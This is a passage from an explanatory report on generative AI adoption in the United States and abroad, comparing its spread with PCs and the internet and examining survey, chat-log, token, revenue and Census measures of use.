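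But GPT-2 is a poor match for the other starting points. Anyone with enough money could take an Apple II home in 1977 and use it. In 2019, people generally had to download GPT-2 and run it with code, and its writing was too unreliable for most office work. An equally early start for the internet would be the public release of the World Wide Web in 1991, in which case the internet took ten years to reach 42 percent of workers. GPT-3 is a stronger candidate because companies sold writing tools built on it before ChatGPT existed. ChatGPT is still the most natural starting point for measuring how quickly the public took up generative AI, because few people could have adopted the technology before its release.

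The question of how fast AI has spread is almost meaningless under a broader definition of AI. Epoch AI cites a report that Google was running transformer models in its search engine, for billions of users, before the current wave of generative AI. If using that search engine counts as adopting AI, most people online had adopted it before they used a chatbot.

Another approach ignores the start date and compares how fast each technology spread once a substantial share of people used it. The next table does this with the revised RPS figures, the historical figures for overall use from Bick and colleagues and the St. Louis Fed, and Esposito and Zhang's figures for computers and the internet at work.

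| Use in the United States | Earlier share | Later share | Points gained per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI, any use | 45% (August 2024) | 62% (May 2026) | about 10 |
| Internet, any use | about 40% (2000) | about 60% (2002) | about 10 |
| PCs, any use | about 40% (1993) | 66% (2001) | about 3 |
| Generative AI, for work | 33% (August 2024) | 45% (May 2026) | 6.8 |
| Internet, for work | 16% (1997) | 42% (2001) | 6.5 |
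| Computers, for work | 25% (1984) | 46% (1993) | 2.3 |

On this measure, AI and the internet spread at about the same pace, roughly three times as fast as PCs. AI's lead over the internet therefore comes from its first two years. Since then, AI has gained American users about as quickly as the internet did around 2000. The historical figures are rough. Internet use at work jumped from 26 percent in 2000 to 42 percent in 2001, but part of that increase may be due to a change in the survey question.

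### Households, devices and networks

Epoch AI's historical curves show the share of households using a technology, but its ChatGPT figures show the share of individuals. If every household has two adults, and one of them uses AI in 60 percent of households, the individual rate is only 30 percent. Counting individuals therefore makes AI adoption look slower, so the mismatch cannot explain AI's lead. Esposito and Zhang's comparison for the home has the same bias. They find that 39 to 45 percent of adults used generative AI five to six years after GPT-2. Household internet access reached that level in its fifth year, PC ownership in its 22nd, and electric service in its 26th, counting from the Niagara transmission line of 1896.

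Counting ownership for older technologies but use for AI makes AI's spread look faster by comparison. A family in 1920 that made its calls from a telephone in the local shop did not count as a household with a telephone, but would have said yes if a surveyor had asked whether they ever used one. Buying IBM's first PC cost at least $1,565, more than $5,000 in today's money, whereas someone can become a ChatGPT user by typing one question into a free website.

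AI also spread over networks and devices that people already had. Electricity companies had to run wires to each house, and early internet users needed a computer, a modem and a subscription. By 2022, 96.8 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 lived in a household with internet access, according to census data that Bick and colleagues cite. Anthropic says AI spread quickly partly because this infrastructure already existed and partly because people can use AI by typing or speaking, without special training.

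Workplace figures allow an estimate of how much the infrastructure matters. In 1997 about half of employed Americans used a computer at work, according to figures collected by Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a US research organisation. Sixteen percent used the internet there. Almost nobody could go online at work without a computer, so about a third of those with a computer at work used the internet there, two and a half years after it opened to commercial traffic. In August 2024, 33 percent of workers used generative AI for their job, and nearly all workers had a phone or computer that could run it. Among workers who already had the equipment, AI and the internet therefore spread at a similar speed, with AI reaching about a third of them less than a year sooner.

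AI reached more workers sooner, but much of the difference reflects the order in which the technologies arrived. The internet could spread only as people got computers, and both were already widespread when ChatGPT was released.

### The technologies left out

Epoch AI's trend includes only technologies that reached 70 percent of households. It excludes even the internet, which had not passed that threshold when the data ended in 2005. Leaving out technologies that stalled or failed probably makes past adoption look faster than it was, so AI's lead over a typical technology may be larger than the comparison suggests.

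The same omission weakens the claim that AI spread faster than *every* earlier technology. A sample of lasting successes leaves out products that spread very quickly and then lost most of their users, such as Pokémon Go, one of the two possible exceptions to ChatGPT's record as the fastest-growing consumer app. The sample also can't help predict whether AI will reach 70 percent adoption, because every technology in it did. At its recent pace, the RPS adoption rate would reach 70 percent in the spring of 2027, less than five years after ChatGPT's release, but growth may slow before then.

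Wagener also claims that each general-purpose technology has spread faster than the one before. This fits the sequence from electricity to PCs to the internet, but technologies that businesses install can spread much more slowly. General Motors installed the first industrial robot in 1961. Goldschlag reports that 60 years later only 12 percent of US manufacturing establishments used robots, and 31 percent of those making transport equipment. Most of the technologies in Epoch AI's chart are household goods, and an AI system that a factory has to build into its machinery may spread more like robots than like ChatGPT.

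Social media is a closer precedent for chatbots, because it was also free and ran on equipment people already owned. The share of American adults using it rose from 5 percent in 2005 to over 40 percent in 2010, according to Goldschlag. Generative AI passed 40 percent in under two years. Facebook took eight years from its founding to reach a billion monthly users, while ChatGPT had a billion weekly users in less than four. But Facebook's billion was about 40 percent of the roughly 2.5 billion people online in 2012, while ChatGPT's was about 17 percent of everyone online when it reached that number.

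### Hours of use and the cost of adopting

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the comparison with PCs ignores how many hours people spend using each technology and how much more a PC cost than access to a chatbot. They say that, depending on the measure, people may have adopted generative AI much more slowly than they adopted PCs.

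The objection about hours is probably correct for the early years. Bick and colleagues estimate that workers used generative AI in 1 to 5 percent of all US work hours in 2024. The Census Bureau did not measure how long people used computers in 1984, but a quarter of workers used them. If those workers spent a fifth of their time at a computer, or about 1.6 hours of an eight-hour day, computers accounted for 5 percent of all work hours, the top of the range for AI. Secretaries and other office staff were among the heaviest adopters, and many probably spent far longer than that at a keyboard.

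Hours are also an imperfect measure, because someone who drafts a letter with AI in five minutes may get as much done as a typist did in an hour. Still, the early figures are consistent with light use of AI, and Bick and colleagues now describe adoption in the United States as widespread but shallow.

The objection about cost is weaker. A low price can help a technology spread quickly, and a measure of diffusion should count the users it attracts like any others. Bick and colleagues name low cost as a likely reason for AI's rapid spread outside work. If a government wants to know how many people may soon rely on chatbots for medical or legal advice, the number of users matters, whether or not they pay.

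Cost matters for judging how much people value the technology. An office's purchase of a PC in 1984, like a farmer's first acre of hybrid corn, was better evidence of commitment than a visit to a free chatbot. Paying for a chatbot subscription is more like buying a PC, but the great majority of ChatGPT's users don't pay. Bick and colleagues accept that equal adoption rates at work don't imply equal benefits.

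### When technologies arrive and how much countries use them

Comparisons within the United States leave out the time that technologies take to reach other countries. The economists Diego Comin, Bart Hobijn and Martí Mestieri have studied this delay using two centuries of data. They separate the adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, from how intensively the country then uses it. Fink and colleagues explain the method and apply it to 31 technologies in 139 countries.

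In a simplified form, the model for one technology in one country is

y = a + bt + c × ln(t − τ − D)

where y is the logarithm of how much the country uses the technology, measured for example in kilowatt-hours of electricity or numbers of telephones. The year is t, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag, so t − τ − D is the number of years since the technology arrived. The term bt captures steady growth over time. The constant a moves the whole curve up or down, and differences in it between countries mainly reflect how intensively they use the technology.

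The effect of a late arrival fades over time. Suppose c equals 1 and a technology reaches one country 5 years after its invention and another, otherwise identical, after 25. Thirty years after the invention, the first country has had the technology for 25 years and the second for 5, so the second uses a fifth as much. After 125 years, they have had it for 120 and 100 years, and the second uses five-sixths as much. A difference in intensity doesn't fade. If both countries get the technology at the same time but a is lower by the logarithm of 2 in one of them, that country uses half as much as the other at every date.

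Use climbs steeply in a country where a technology has recently arrived, then flattens. A country that adopted early but uses the technology sparingly has a usage curve with the same shape as the leader's, only lower. This difference in shape lets researchers estimate the effects of late arrival and sparing use separately.

In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), Comin and Mestieri found that poor countries came to receive new technologies almost as soon as rich ones did, but fell further behind in how intensively they used them. They attribute much of the divergence in income during the twentieth century to this widening gap in intensity. Fink and colleagues, who included more recent technologies, also find that adoption lags fell faster in developing economies. Across all the technologies they studied, the average lag was 41 years, and developing economies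 used technologies about 53 percent as intensively as advanced ones. For technologies introduced since 2000, they see signs that the gap in intensity is narrowing.

Generative AI was probably unusually fast on the first of these measures. Microsoft's reports cover 147 economies less than four years after ChatGPT's release, while the average lag for technologies since 2000 was 15 years. Even measured from the publication of the transformer in 2017, AI reached most of the world in under a decade. Use after arrival has also grown quickly in at least one other country, South Korea. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), a survey of Korean workers, found that generative AI initially spread much faster there than the internet had, and that adoption rates were about twice those in the United States.

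Older technologies give less reason to expect that countries will use AI equally. Vietnam got PCs without much trouble, but it took until 1994 to have as many per person as the United States had in 1980. Now that people almost everywhere can open a chatbot, countries will differ mostly in how many people use AI and how much they do with it.

### What a like-for-like comparison would need

To compare the technologies fairly, researchers would ask the same population the same question about each one, over the same period of use. They would start from the same stage of each technology, or compare the technologies at the same level of adoption, as in the calculation of points gained per year. They would also record hours of use and what people paid.

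European surveys come closest to meeting the first of these requirements. *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's* (2026) uses a European survey programme that since 2002 has asked people about their internet use in the previous three months, and since 2025 has asked the same about generative AI. It compares the two technologies across 16 countries at points when similar shares of people used them, so it doesn't need a launch date for either. This design works well for comparing who adopts each technology, but it is less useful for comparing how fast they spread, because the data miss the internet's first years and include hardly any history for AI.

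The available evidence shows that generative AI reached a given share of American adults and workers faster than PCs did, whichever plausible start dates one chooses, if adoption means any use at all. AI also spread faster than the internet when counting from ChatGPT's release, but that lead depends on the start date and on the computers and connections already in place from the internet's own spread. AI's lead over electricity and the telephone is too large for any of these choices to reverse, though it mostly reflects how much easier it is to open a website than to wire a house.

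The broader claim, that AI has spread faster than any technology in history, goes beyond the evidence. A few apps may have grown faster, the historical samples leave out fads, and early computers could well be ahead in the workplace when measured by hours of use. The dispute about hours may never be settled, because the 1984 survey recorded whether workers used a computer, but not for how long.

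## How much people use AI: frequency, hours, tasks and tokens

The RPS asks workers how long they use AI, a question the 1984 survey of computer use did not ask about computers, and has asked it in the same form every quarter since November 2024. It also asks how often people use AI, how much time it saves them and, since August 2025, which tasks they use it for. AI companies' token counts and revenue figures measure use from the supplier's side and include work that AI does with nobody present.

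### Frequency of use

In November 2025, 40.7 percent of US workers used generative AI for their job, but only 12 percent had used it every workday of the previous week. The changes that Allen reports imply that these figures were 31.0 and 9.1 percent a year earlier. The share of users who were daily users therefore stayed at about 29 percent.

Weekly use shows the same pattern through the newest RPS wave, from May 2026. The St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog post *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that 45.2 percent of workers in that wave used AI for their job and 39.2 percent had used it in the previous week. Weekly users were thus about 87 percent of all users, almost exactly the share in November. If daily users were still 29 percent of all users, about 13 percent of workers used AI every workday in May.

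The polling company Gallup found the same rate a few months earlier. In its February 2026 survey of 23,717 employees, 13 percent used AI daily, 28 percent used it at least a few times a week and 50 percent used it at all, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). In 2023, Gallup found that 21 percent used AI at all and, according to Epoch AI, 11 percent used it at least a few times a week. The share of employees using AI more than doubled between the two surveys, while those using it at least a few times a week remained a little over half of all users.

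Surveys agree much better on daily use than on any use. For late 2025, Fortune (2026) reports that Gallup found 12 percent of workers using AI daily and nearly half using it at least a few times a year. A survey by Jonathan Hartley and colleagues put any use at 36 percent in December, and a third of those users used AI daily, which is also 12 percent of workers. People can easily say whether they do something every day, but whether someone who asked a chatbot two questions last spring "uses AI" depends on the wording of the question and the person's mood. The daily rate is therefore probably more reliable for tracking change over time.

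Small differences in definition affect measures of how often people use AI. Hayes and Northup, in *AI powers into the workplace*, report that one in five workers worldwide use AI nearly every day and that half use it several times a week. Their survey, for the payroll company ADP, covers many countries, and "nearly every day" includes people who skip a day or two. Measures also differ in whom they count. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* states that a quarter of users use generative AI every day, but this is a share of users rather than workers and includes personal use.

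Frequency is also a poor measure of how much people use AI. Someone who asks one question each morning counts as a daily user, but a colleague who works with AI all day on Monday and Tuesday and not at all for the rest of the week does not.

### Hours assisted by AI

To estimate hours, the RPS asks people who used generative AI for their job in the previous week whether they used it on one workday, more than one, or every workday. It then asks whether they spent less than 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four hours actively using it on those days. Bick, Blandin and Deming explain in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* that each pair of answers implies a lower and an upper bound on hours of use. Their series reports the midpoint as a share of all hours worked.

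Someone who worked five eight-hour days and reported using AI on "more than one" day, for "15 minutes to an hour" a day, could have used it for as little as half an hour (two days of 15 minutes) or as much as four hours (four days of an hour). The midpoint is 2.25 hours, or 5.6 percent of the work week, but the upper bound is eight times the lower one.

In the published version of their paper on AI's rapid adoption, Bick and colleagues estimate that generative AI assisted between 1 and 7 percent of all US work hours in late 2024. The midpoint in their series for that time is 4.1 percent, but the survey answers don't show that the true share is close to it. Comparisons over time are more reliable than the estimated share itself, because the answer brackets have stayed the same.

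By the second quarter of 2026, the share of hours assisted by AI had risen to 6.3 percent, with most of the increase coming early. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* gives a figure of 5.7 percent for mid-2025, so the share rose by only about 0.6 points over the following year, while the adoption rate for work rose by eight to ten points. People who started using AI recently may use it less than earlier adopters did, although some of the slowdown could be chance in surveys of this size.

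Chance has a much larger effect on figures for single occupations. Among production workers, such as machine operators and assemblers, the share of hours assisted was 3.2, 5.7, 3.7 and 5.7 percent in four consecutive quarters, which is more than factory work changed in a year. Each wave of the RPS has about 5,000 respondents, and only a few hundred can be production workers, so a ministry watching one industry should average several quarters before drawing any conclusion.

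### Hours saved

The RPS asks the same weekly users how many more hours they would have needed to do the same amount of work without AI. They choose from brackets ranging from less than one hour to more than four, and people who did not use AI count as saving no time. Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, put the time saved at 1.41 percent of all work hours in the last quarter of 2024. It rose to 1.62 and then 1.81 percent in the first two quarters of 2025, dipped to 1.75 percent in the third, and reached 2.00 percent in the fourth. In the first two quarters of 2026 it was 2.16 and 2.17 percent.

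The table applies the RPS rates to a group of 100 workers who each work 40 hours, or 4,000 hours in total, to show the steps from adoption to time saved. It assumes that AI users work the same hours as everyone else.

| For every 100 workers | Late 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI for their job | 31 | 45 |
| Used it in the previous week | 26 | 39 |
| Hours assisted by AI | 164 | 252 |
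| Hours saved | 56 | 87 |
| Hours assisted per weekly user | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Hours saved per weekly user | 2.1 | 2.2 |

An adoption rate of 45 percent corresponds to a time saving of about 2 percent across all workers. Of every 100 workers, 45 were users, but six of those did not use AI that week. The other 39 used it for about a sixth of their hours, and each hour of use saved them about 20 minutes.

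Almost all the growth since 2024 comes from the first two rows. Per weekly user, hours assisted and hours saved have barely changed. Bick and colleagues also find, by direct calculation, that average weekly hours among people who use AI for work have been flat since November 2024, while hours of use outside work have risen slightly. The FRED Blog concludes from the rising totals that people who already used AI are "leaning on it more heavily", but the totals would have risen anyway as more people started using it.

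AI can become more useful even while hours of use stay flat, since a better model might finish in ten minutes what used to take thirty. If that were happening, we would expect users to report saving more time, and so far they haven't.

### How far to trust reported savings

To answer the question about savings, people have to estimate how long their week's work would have taken without AI. Few workers time themselves with and without AI, so most are guessing, and the answer brackets make the guesses coarser. The open-ended top bracket, four hours or more, matters most. In November 2024, 20.5 percent of weekly users chose it, according to ITIF's *Frequent Generative AI Users Report Saving Hours Weekly at Work* (2025). Counting each of them as saving eight hours instead of four would add 0.8 hours to the average for all weekly users, which is a little over two hours.

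The design of the question also pushes the estimate upward, because respondents can't report a loss. Someone who took longer with a chatbot than they would have alone, because they spent an afternoon correcting its mistakes, can report no less than "less than one hour" saved. The question also leaves out time lost by colleagues. If a manager saves an hour by sending out a long AI-written report, and five people each lose 20 minutes reading it, the organisation loses 40 minutes overall, but the manager will truthfully report an hour saved.

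Estimates of time saved can also be too high when people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. An analyst who uses AI to make ten charts when only two were needed may correctly say that the same output would have taken another five hours without it. But without AI the analyst would have made only two charts, so the time actually saved was less than five hours.

The RPS can also undercount generative AI use, because it captures only use that people notice. Many don't think of automatic writing suggestions or a search engine's summary as generative AI. Bick and colleagues therefore treat their adoption rates as a lower bound.

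Two checks suggest that the reported savings are plausible. The first is whether savings rise with use, and they do. The St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* reports that a third of daily users saved at least four hours a week, compared with about a tenth of people who used AI on only one day. The second is a comparison with experiments and workplace studies. Saving 20 minutes for each hour of use implies that people work about a third faster with AI, and a review cited by The Economist found average gains of 15 to 30 percent in real workplaces. The self-reported gains are a little higher, which could be because people exaggerate or because they tend to use AI where it helps most. The comparison is loose because the wide brackets leave the hours of use so uncertain. If AI assisted 7 percent of work hours in late 2024, each hour of use saved 12 minutes, but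 if it assisted 1 percent, each hour saved well over an hour.

Hours saved do not measure extra output, because people may spend the time on other work, more careful work or breaks.

### Which tasks people use AI for

In September 2026 Bick, Blandin, Deming and Tyler Schumacher published the first nationally representative measures of AI use by detailed task, based on nearly 14,000 workers in four RPS waves from August 2025 to May 2026. O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor, lists about 2,000 detailed work activities, from preparing research reports to driving trucks, which is too many to include in one questionnaire.

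The survey matches each worker's job title to an official occupation and shows the worker the ten tasks that O*NET rates as most important for that occupation. Workers tick the ones they perform, 4.7 on average. Those who use AI for their job then say which of these tasks they regularly use it for. A task's adoption rate is the share of workers performing it who use AI for it.

Bick and colleagues describe workers' use of generative AI as "widespread but shallow". In more than 80 percent of occupations, over 20 percent of workers use it, but only about 40 percent of occupations have adoption rates above 50 percent, and about one in six have rates above 70 percent. Rates are lower for tasks, with about 40 percent of tasks above 20 percent adoption, fewer than 3 percent above 50 percent, and none above 70 percent.

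An occupation can have a higher AI adoption rate than any of its tasks because a worker who uses AI for only one task still counts as a user. Suppose half the analysts in an office use AI only to write reports and the other half use it only to clean data. The adoption rate is 50 percent for each task but 100 percent for the occupation.

| Occupation | Use AI for their job (%) | Task | Use AI for the task (%) |
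|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science researchers | 87.3 | Read documents for technical details | 61.3 |
| Chief executives | 79.7 | Prepare research reports | 60.7 |
| Software developers | 78.8 | Analyse data to identify trends | 57.5 |
| Licensed practical nurses | 10.4 | Drive trucks or other vehicles | 0 |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 7.6 | Collect biological specimens from patients | 0 |

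The rankings were fairly stable from wave to wave, with correlations of about 0.8 for occupations and 0.75 for tasks. Individual entries should be read more cautiously, because the published lists include any occupation or task with at least 20 observations. With only 20, a reported rate of 60 percent has a margin of error of about 21 points, and a task with no reported AI use could have a true rate as high as 14 percent.

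Exposure scores predict some of this variation. The best scores account for 53 percent of the differences in adoption between occupations and 44 percent of those between tasks. The largest misses include receptionists and medical secretaries. One widely used score predicts that 54 and 61 percent of them use AI, but only 7.6 and 16.8 percent do. These jobs involve confidential records and fixed procedures, and the people in them often have little say over their tools. Among special education teachers, 70.9 percent use AI, almost twice the predicted share. Bick and colleagues suggest that people with more freedom to organise their own work find uses that the scores don't account for, but their data can't test this directly.

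The task a worker is doing accounts for only 11 percent of the variation in whether they use AI for it, so even a perfect score for each task would predict poorly who uses AI. Adding the worker's age, education, race and sex raises this to only 13 percent, while adding the worker's identity raises it to 44 percent. Two accountants of the same age with the same duties often differ in whether they use AI, and one who uses it for invoices tends to use it for their other tasks too.

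One reason may be that people learn to use AI on one task and then apply the skill to others. Workers who had used AI for at least six months used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in the same occupation. But enthusiasts both start earlier and use AI for more tasks, so this gap could reflect enthusiasm rather than learning. To separate the two, Bick and colleagues took a given task and predicted each worker's AI use on their other tasks from how often other people use AI for those tasks. When predicted use was 10 percentage points higher, the worker was 5 to 7 percentage points more likely to use AI on the given task.

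That result holds only if enthusiasts did not choose jobs full of tasks that suit AI. The researchers could compare workers within broad occupational groups, but tasks varied too little within detailed occupations for a useful test. If learning spreads in this way, people should use AI more as they gain experience. Hours per user have stayed flat so far, though a steady arrival of beginners could hide an increase among experienced workers.

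### Why chat logs give a different picture

AI companies can study which tasks people use AI for without surveying them. They have a model assign each conversation in a sample to an O*NET task, then publish each task's share of the conversations. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with logs from OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, using 332 task categories. A correlation of 1 between two sources would mean that they gave proportional shares to every task, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

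| Sources compared | Correlation of task shares | Correlation of task rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Survey and Claude | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Survey and ChatGPT | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Survey and Copilot | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| ChatGPT and Claude | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| ChatGPT and Copilot | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| Claude and Copilot | 0.08 | 0.62 |

All the correlations of shares are below 0.4, including those between different companies' logs. The rankings agree better because most of the disagreement about shares comes from a few very large categories. One category accounts for between half and two thirds of the squared difference between the survey and each company's logs.

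For ChatGPT that category is "edit written materials or documents", which accounts for 15 percent of messages. Only 2.4 percent of American workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists this task. Far more people edit text, but O*NET treats their editing as part of a larger task, such as preparing a report or drafting a contract. A request to tidy a paragraph usually contains no sign of whether it came from a lawyer or a nurse, so the model that sorts the chats gives it the generic label. For Claude the outsized category is designing computer systems, at 17 percent, and for Copilot it is gathering information, at 23 percent. The largest category in the survey, directing an organisation's operations, accounts for only 4 percent of AI use and is almost absent from ChatGPT's logs.

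Correct labels would not remove the whole difference, because logs count chats and the survey counts people. Bick and colleagues write the number of chats about a task as

C = ω × a × n

where ω is the task's share of all work, a is the share of people doing the task who use AI for it, and n is the number of chats it takes to get help with the task once. Suppose twice as many people write reports as write code, and 40 percent of each group use AI. If a report takes two chats and a piece of code takes ten, coding will produce 71 percent of the chats even though report writers make up two thirds of the AI users. A large share of chats can therefore mean that a task is common, that many people use AI for it, or that it takes a lot of back and forth.

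The logs also differ from one another. OpenAI classifies single messages, while Anthropic and Microsoft classify whole conversations, and Microsoft may divide one conversation among several tasks. The ChatGPT and Claude samples exclude accounts provided by employers, and programmers are more likely to choose Claude. The Claude data came out in March 2025, before the survey began asking about tasks. Much of the disagreement between ChatGPT and Claude was about fine distinctions between tasks. Grouping the tasks into nine broad types raises their correlation to 0.94, though Copilot still matches neither of them.

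The criticism applies most strongly to several recent studies of AI and jobs that use the logs to measure how much each occupation uses AI. These studies take Claude's task shares and assign each task to the occupations that O*NET links it to. If the chats labelled as editing come from all kinds of people, this method attributes the work of lawyers, nurses and students to professional editors. The survey's adoption rates are a better input because they start from the worker's occupation.

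The survey has limits too. It gives equal weight to a task someone does with AI for ten minutes a month and one that takes up half their week, whereas the logs reflect volume. It also shows each worker only ten tasks. Earlier RPS waves asked about basic activities instead, and writing ranked first, as it does in ChatGPT's logs. Deming, who co-authored both the survey and OpenAI's study, recommends with his colleagues that companies sort chats by basic activity instead of using O*NET.

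### Tokens and work without a person present

Surveys can miss work that AI does unattended, and this gap is likely to grow. The RPS asks how long people spent *actively* using AI. A programmer might spend 20 minutes instructing an agent, an AI system that carries out a job over many steps, and then leave it working for six hours. The RPS would record only the 20 minutes. Its question about time savings could capture more of the benefit, but the highest answer is "more than four hours", so savings of five hours and fifty hours would be recorded the same way. If a company runs an agent that sorts invoices overnight, perhaps no worker would think of it as something they use.

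Token counts include all of this, because a model processes and generates tokens whether or not anyone is watching. OpenAI's APIs processed 15 billion tokens a minute early in 2026. That is about 11 billion words a minute, as much as 45 million people could read at 250 words a minute without stopping. Google was processing about twice as many tokens by October. People never see most of this text, so surveys would be a poor way to measure it.

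Token volume can also grow at a very different pace from the number of users. Epoch AI cites OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that token volume across the company's systems rose 50-fold between November 2023 and October 2024. The number of ChatGPT users roughly tripled in that time, so tokens per user may have increased as much as 20-fold. Pew Research Center surveys, however, found that how often Americans said they interacted with AI hardly changed between 2022 and 2024. These findings can both be true if people used AI as often as before, but each use, and each piece of software built on the models, consumed far more tokens.

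Token use can grow 20-fold without a 20-fold increase in useful work. Altman did not specify whether he was counting the text that models read, the text they wrote, or both. Models had also begun to give longer answers, which use more tokens even when the extra text is padding. Newer reasoning models write long working notes before they answer, and these count as tokens too. Epoch AI notes that the 50-fold figure came before such models, which have since pushed volumes up further.

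Agents also inflate token counts because they typically send the model the whole record of their work so far at each step. If each of ten steps adds 1,000 tokens to that record, the model processes 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and 10,000 at the last. The total is 55,000 tokens, of which only 10,000 are new material. Redesigning the agent to send only what the model needs could remove most of those tokens and still give the customer the same result.

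A few heavy users can also dominate the total. If 990 of 1,000 customers use 10,000 tokens a day each and the other ten run agents that use 10 million each, those ten account for 91 percent of the tokens. If one of them shuts down a badly designed agent, total volume drops by 9 percent, even though the other 999 customers have changed nothing. Allen raises the possibility that a few areas such as software engineering use enough tokens to justify much of the investment in AI, and says the question needs more research. Companies could help answer it by publishing token counts by industry and separating agent use from chats.

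Token counts also don't account for improvements in the models. Epoch AI found that nearly all paid use of Anthropic's models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, moved to the newest one within two months of its release. A token in late 2026 therefore usually comes from a much more capable model than one in 2024. Longer answers and repeated reading make token counts overstate the growth in useful work, while better models make them understate it, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

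### Revenue and prices

Revenue has an advantage over all the other measures because it shows that customers found the service worth paying for. The combined annual revenue of the major AI companies grew more than tenfold in the two years after ChatGPT's early success, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's token volume grew even faster, increasing 50-fold in less than one year. Even allowing for the different companies and periods, the average price of a token must have fallen steeply.

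When prices fall, AI use can grow without any growth in revenue. If a company cuts its price per token by 90 percent and its customers respond by using ten times as many tokens, its revenue stays the same. Revenue then understates the gain to customers, while the tenfold rise in tokens overstates it, because people tend to use cheaper tokens for less valuable work.

Subscriptions further weaken the link between revenue and use, since someone who pays a flat monthly fee brings in the same revenue whether they use the service once or all day. Subscription revenue also leaves out most users. Only about 8 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users pay for it, and the rest may still get a great deal of value from it.

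Adding up different companies' revenue can count the same use twice. If a law firm pays a software company $100 for an AI research tool, and the software company pays $40 of that to OpenAI for tokens, the two suppliers report $140 in total revenue, but the law firm spent only $100. Totals for "AI spending" measure use even less well when they include construction. Tech Newsday reports that Alphabet was doubling its AI expenditure to $180 billion in 2026. Such spending reflects how much AI a company expects people to use in later years, and this year's figure would be the same even if that expectation proved wrong.

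Of all AI revenue, established businesses' payments for tokens probably come closest to measuring economic value. These businesses pay for what they use, can see the bill, and can stop when the work isn't worth it. Payments from start-ups are weaker evidence because investors may be paying for tokens that the start-ups' own customers would not pay for.

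## How many firms use AI, and why surveys disagree

Revenue shows how much businesses pay for AI but not how many of them use it, and estimates of that number differ widely. In September 2026, 55.9 percent of the US companies in data from Ramp, a business spending platform, paid for an AI product. That month, 23.8 percent of US employers told the Census Bureau that they had used AI in the previous two weeks. Estimates varied about as much in mid-2024. Allen cites a review by Crane, Green and Soto of 16 surveys, in which estimates of AI use for work at that time ranged from about 5 to 40 percent.

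### The Census Bureau's two-week survey

The main official source is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). Each year the Bureau draws a new sample of about 1.2 million businesses and divides it into six panels of about 200,000, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026). It contacts a different panel every two weeks, so it reaches each business once every twelve weeks. The sample covers most private employers but leaves out farms, religious organisations, government offices and self-employed people with no staff.

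Businesses don't have to answer the survey. The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Supporting Statement B* (2024) lists an expected response rate of at least 30 percent. By late 2025, the Bureau was receiving about 20,000 answers from each panel of 200,000, or 10 percent.

To correct for missing answers, the Bureau groups businesses by state, industry and size, and gives more weight to answers from groups that reply less often. This corrects for small restaurants replying less often than large ones, but not for restaurants that use AI replying more often than similar ones that don't. Suppose 200 of 1,000 similar businesses use AI, and 15 percent of the users reply but only 10 percent of the others. The Bureau then gets 30 answers from users and 80 from non-users, and estimates an adoption rate of 27 percent instead of 20. The estimate could just as well be too low, if non-users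 reply more often, and the published margins of error don't account for this bias.

New businesses are missing too. The Bureau drew its 2025–26 sample from its 2023 register, so it could not select a company founded in 2024. Allen notes that younger firms tend to be active users of AI, so leaving them out probably lowers the rate a little.

Sampling error is smaller for the national rate than for groups of firms within it. With 20,000 answers, the national margin of error is about half a percentage point at the 90 percent confidence level that the Bureau uses. Only about 440 of those answers come from firms with 250 or more employees, so the margin for that group is nearly four points. For single industries, Goldschlag puts the standard error at one to three points, so a two-point rise in an industry's rate could be impossible to distinguish from sampling error.

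### The wider question of November 2025

From September 2023 the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) reports that 3.7 percent said yes at first. By September 2025 the figure was about 10 percent. The Bureau chose the narrow wording to capture substantial use, which its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) contrasts with simple tasks such as drafting emails. But the wording also excluded a good deal of serious use. A furniture maker that used AI to run its advertising and accounts could truthfully answer no, because neither is part of producing furniture.

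In November 2025 the Bureau changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions", and 17.3 percent of firms said yes. The table shows the series under each wording. The later figures come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tabulation of the Bureau's data by the consultancy Kent Applied.

| Two weeks ending | The question asked about | Firms answering yes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | AI in producing goods or services | 3.7 |
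| September 2025 | AI in producing goods or services | about 10 |
| 16 November 2025 | AI in any business function | 17.3 |
| 5 April 2026 | AI in any business function | 19.8 |
| 4 October 2026 | AI in any business function | 24.6 |
| 18 October 2026 | "Super Intelligence or SI" in any business function | 24.2 |
| 1 November 2026 | "Super Intelligence or SI" in any business function | 25.0 |

The jump from 10 to 17.3 percent reflects a series break, a change in a survey's question or method that means earlier and later figures can't be compared. Under the old question, the rate had risen 3.9 points in a year. At that pace, it would have risen well under one point between September and mid-November, so nearly all of the seven-point jump came from the new wording.

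Multiplying the old figures by 1.7, the ratio of the new national rate to the old one, would not repair the break, because Allen's figures show that the ratio varies by industry. The rate for professional services rose by 10.6 points, from about 22.5 to 33 percent, a factor of 1.5. In manufacturing it rose by 7.5 points, from about 4.7 to 12 percent, a factor of 2.6. Many manufacturers evidently used AI in the office before they used it on the factory floor. That distinction matters less for a consultancy, which mainly sells office work.

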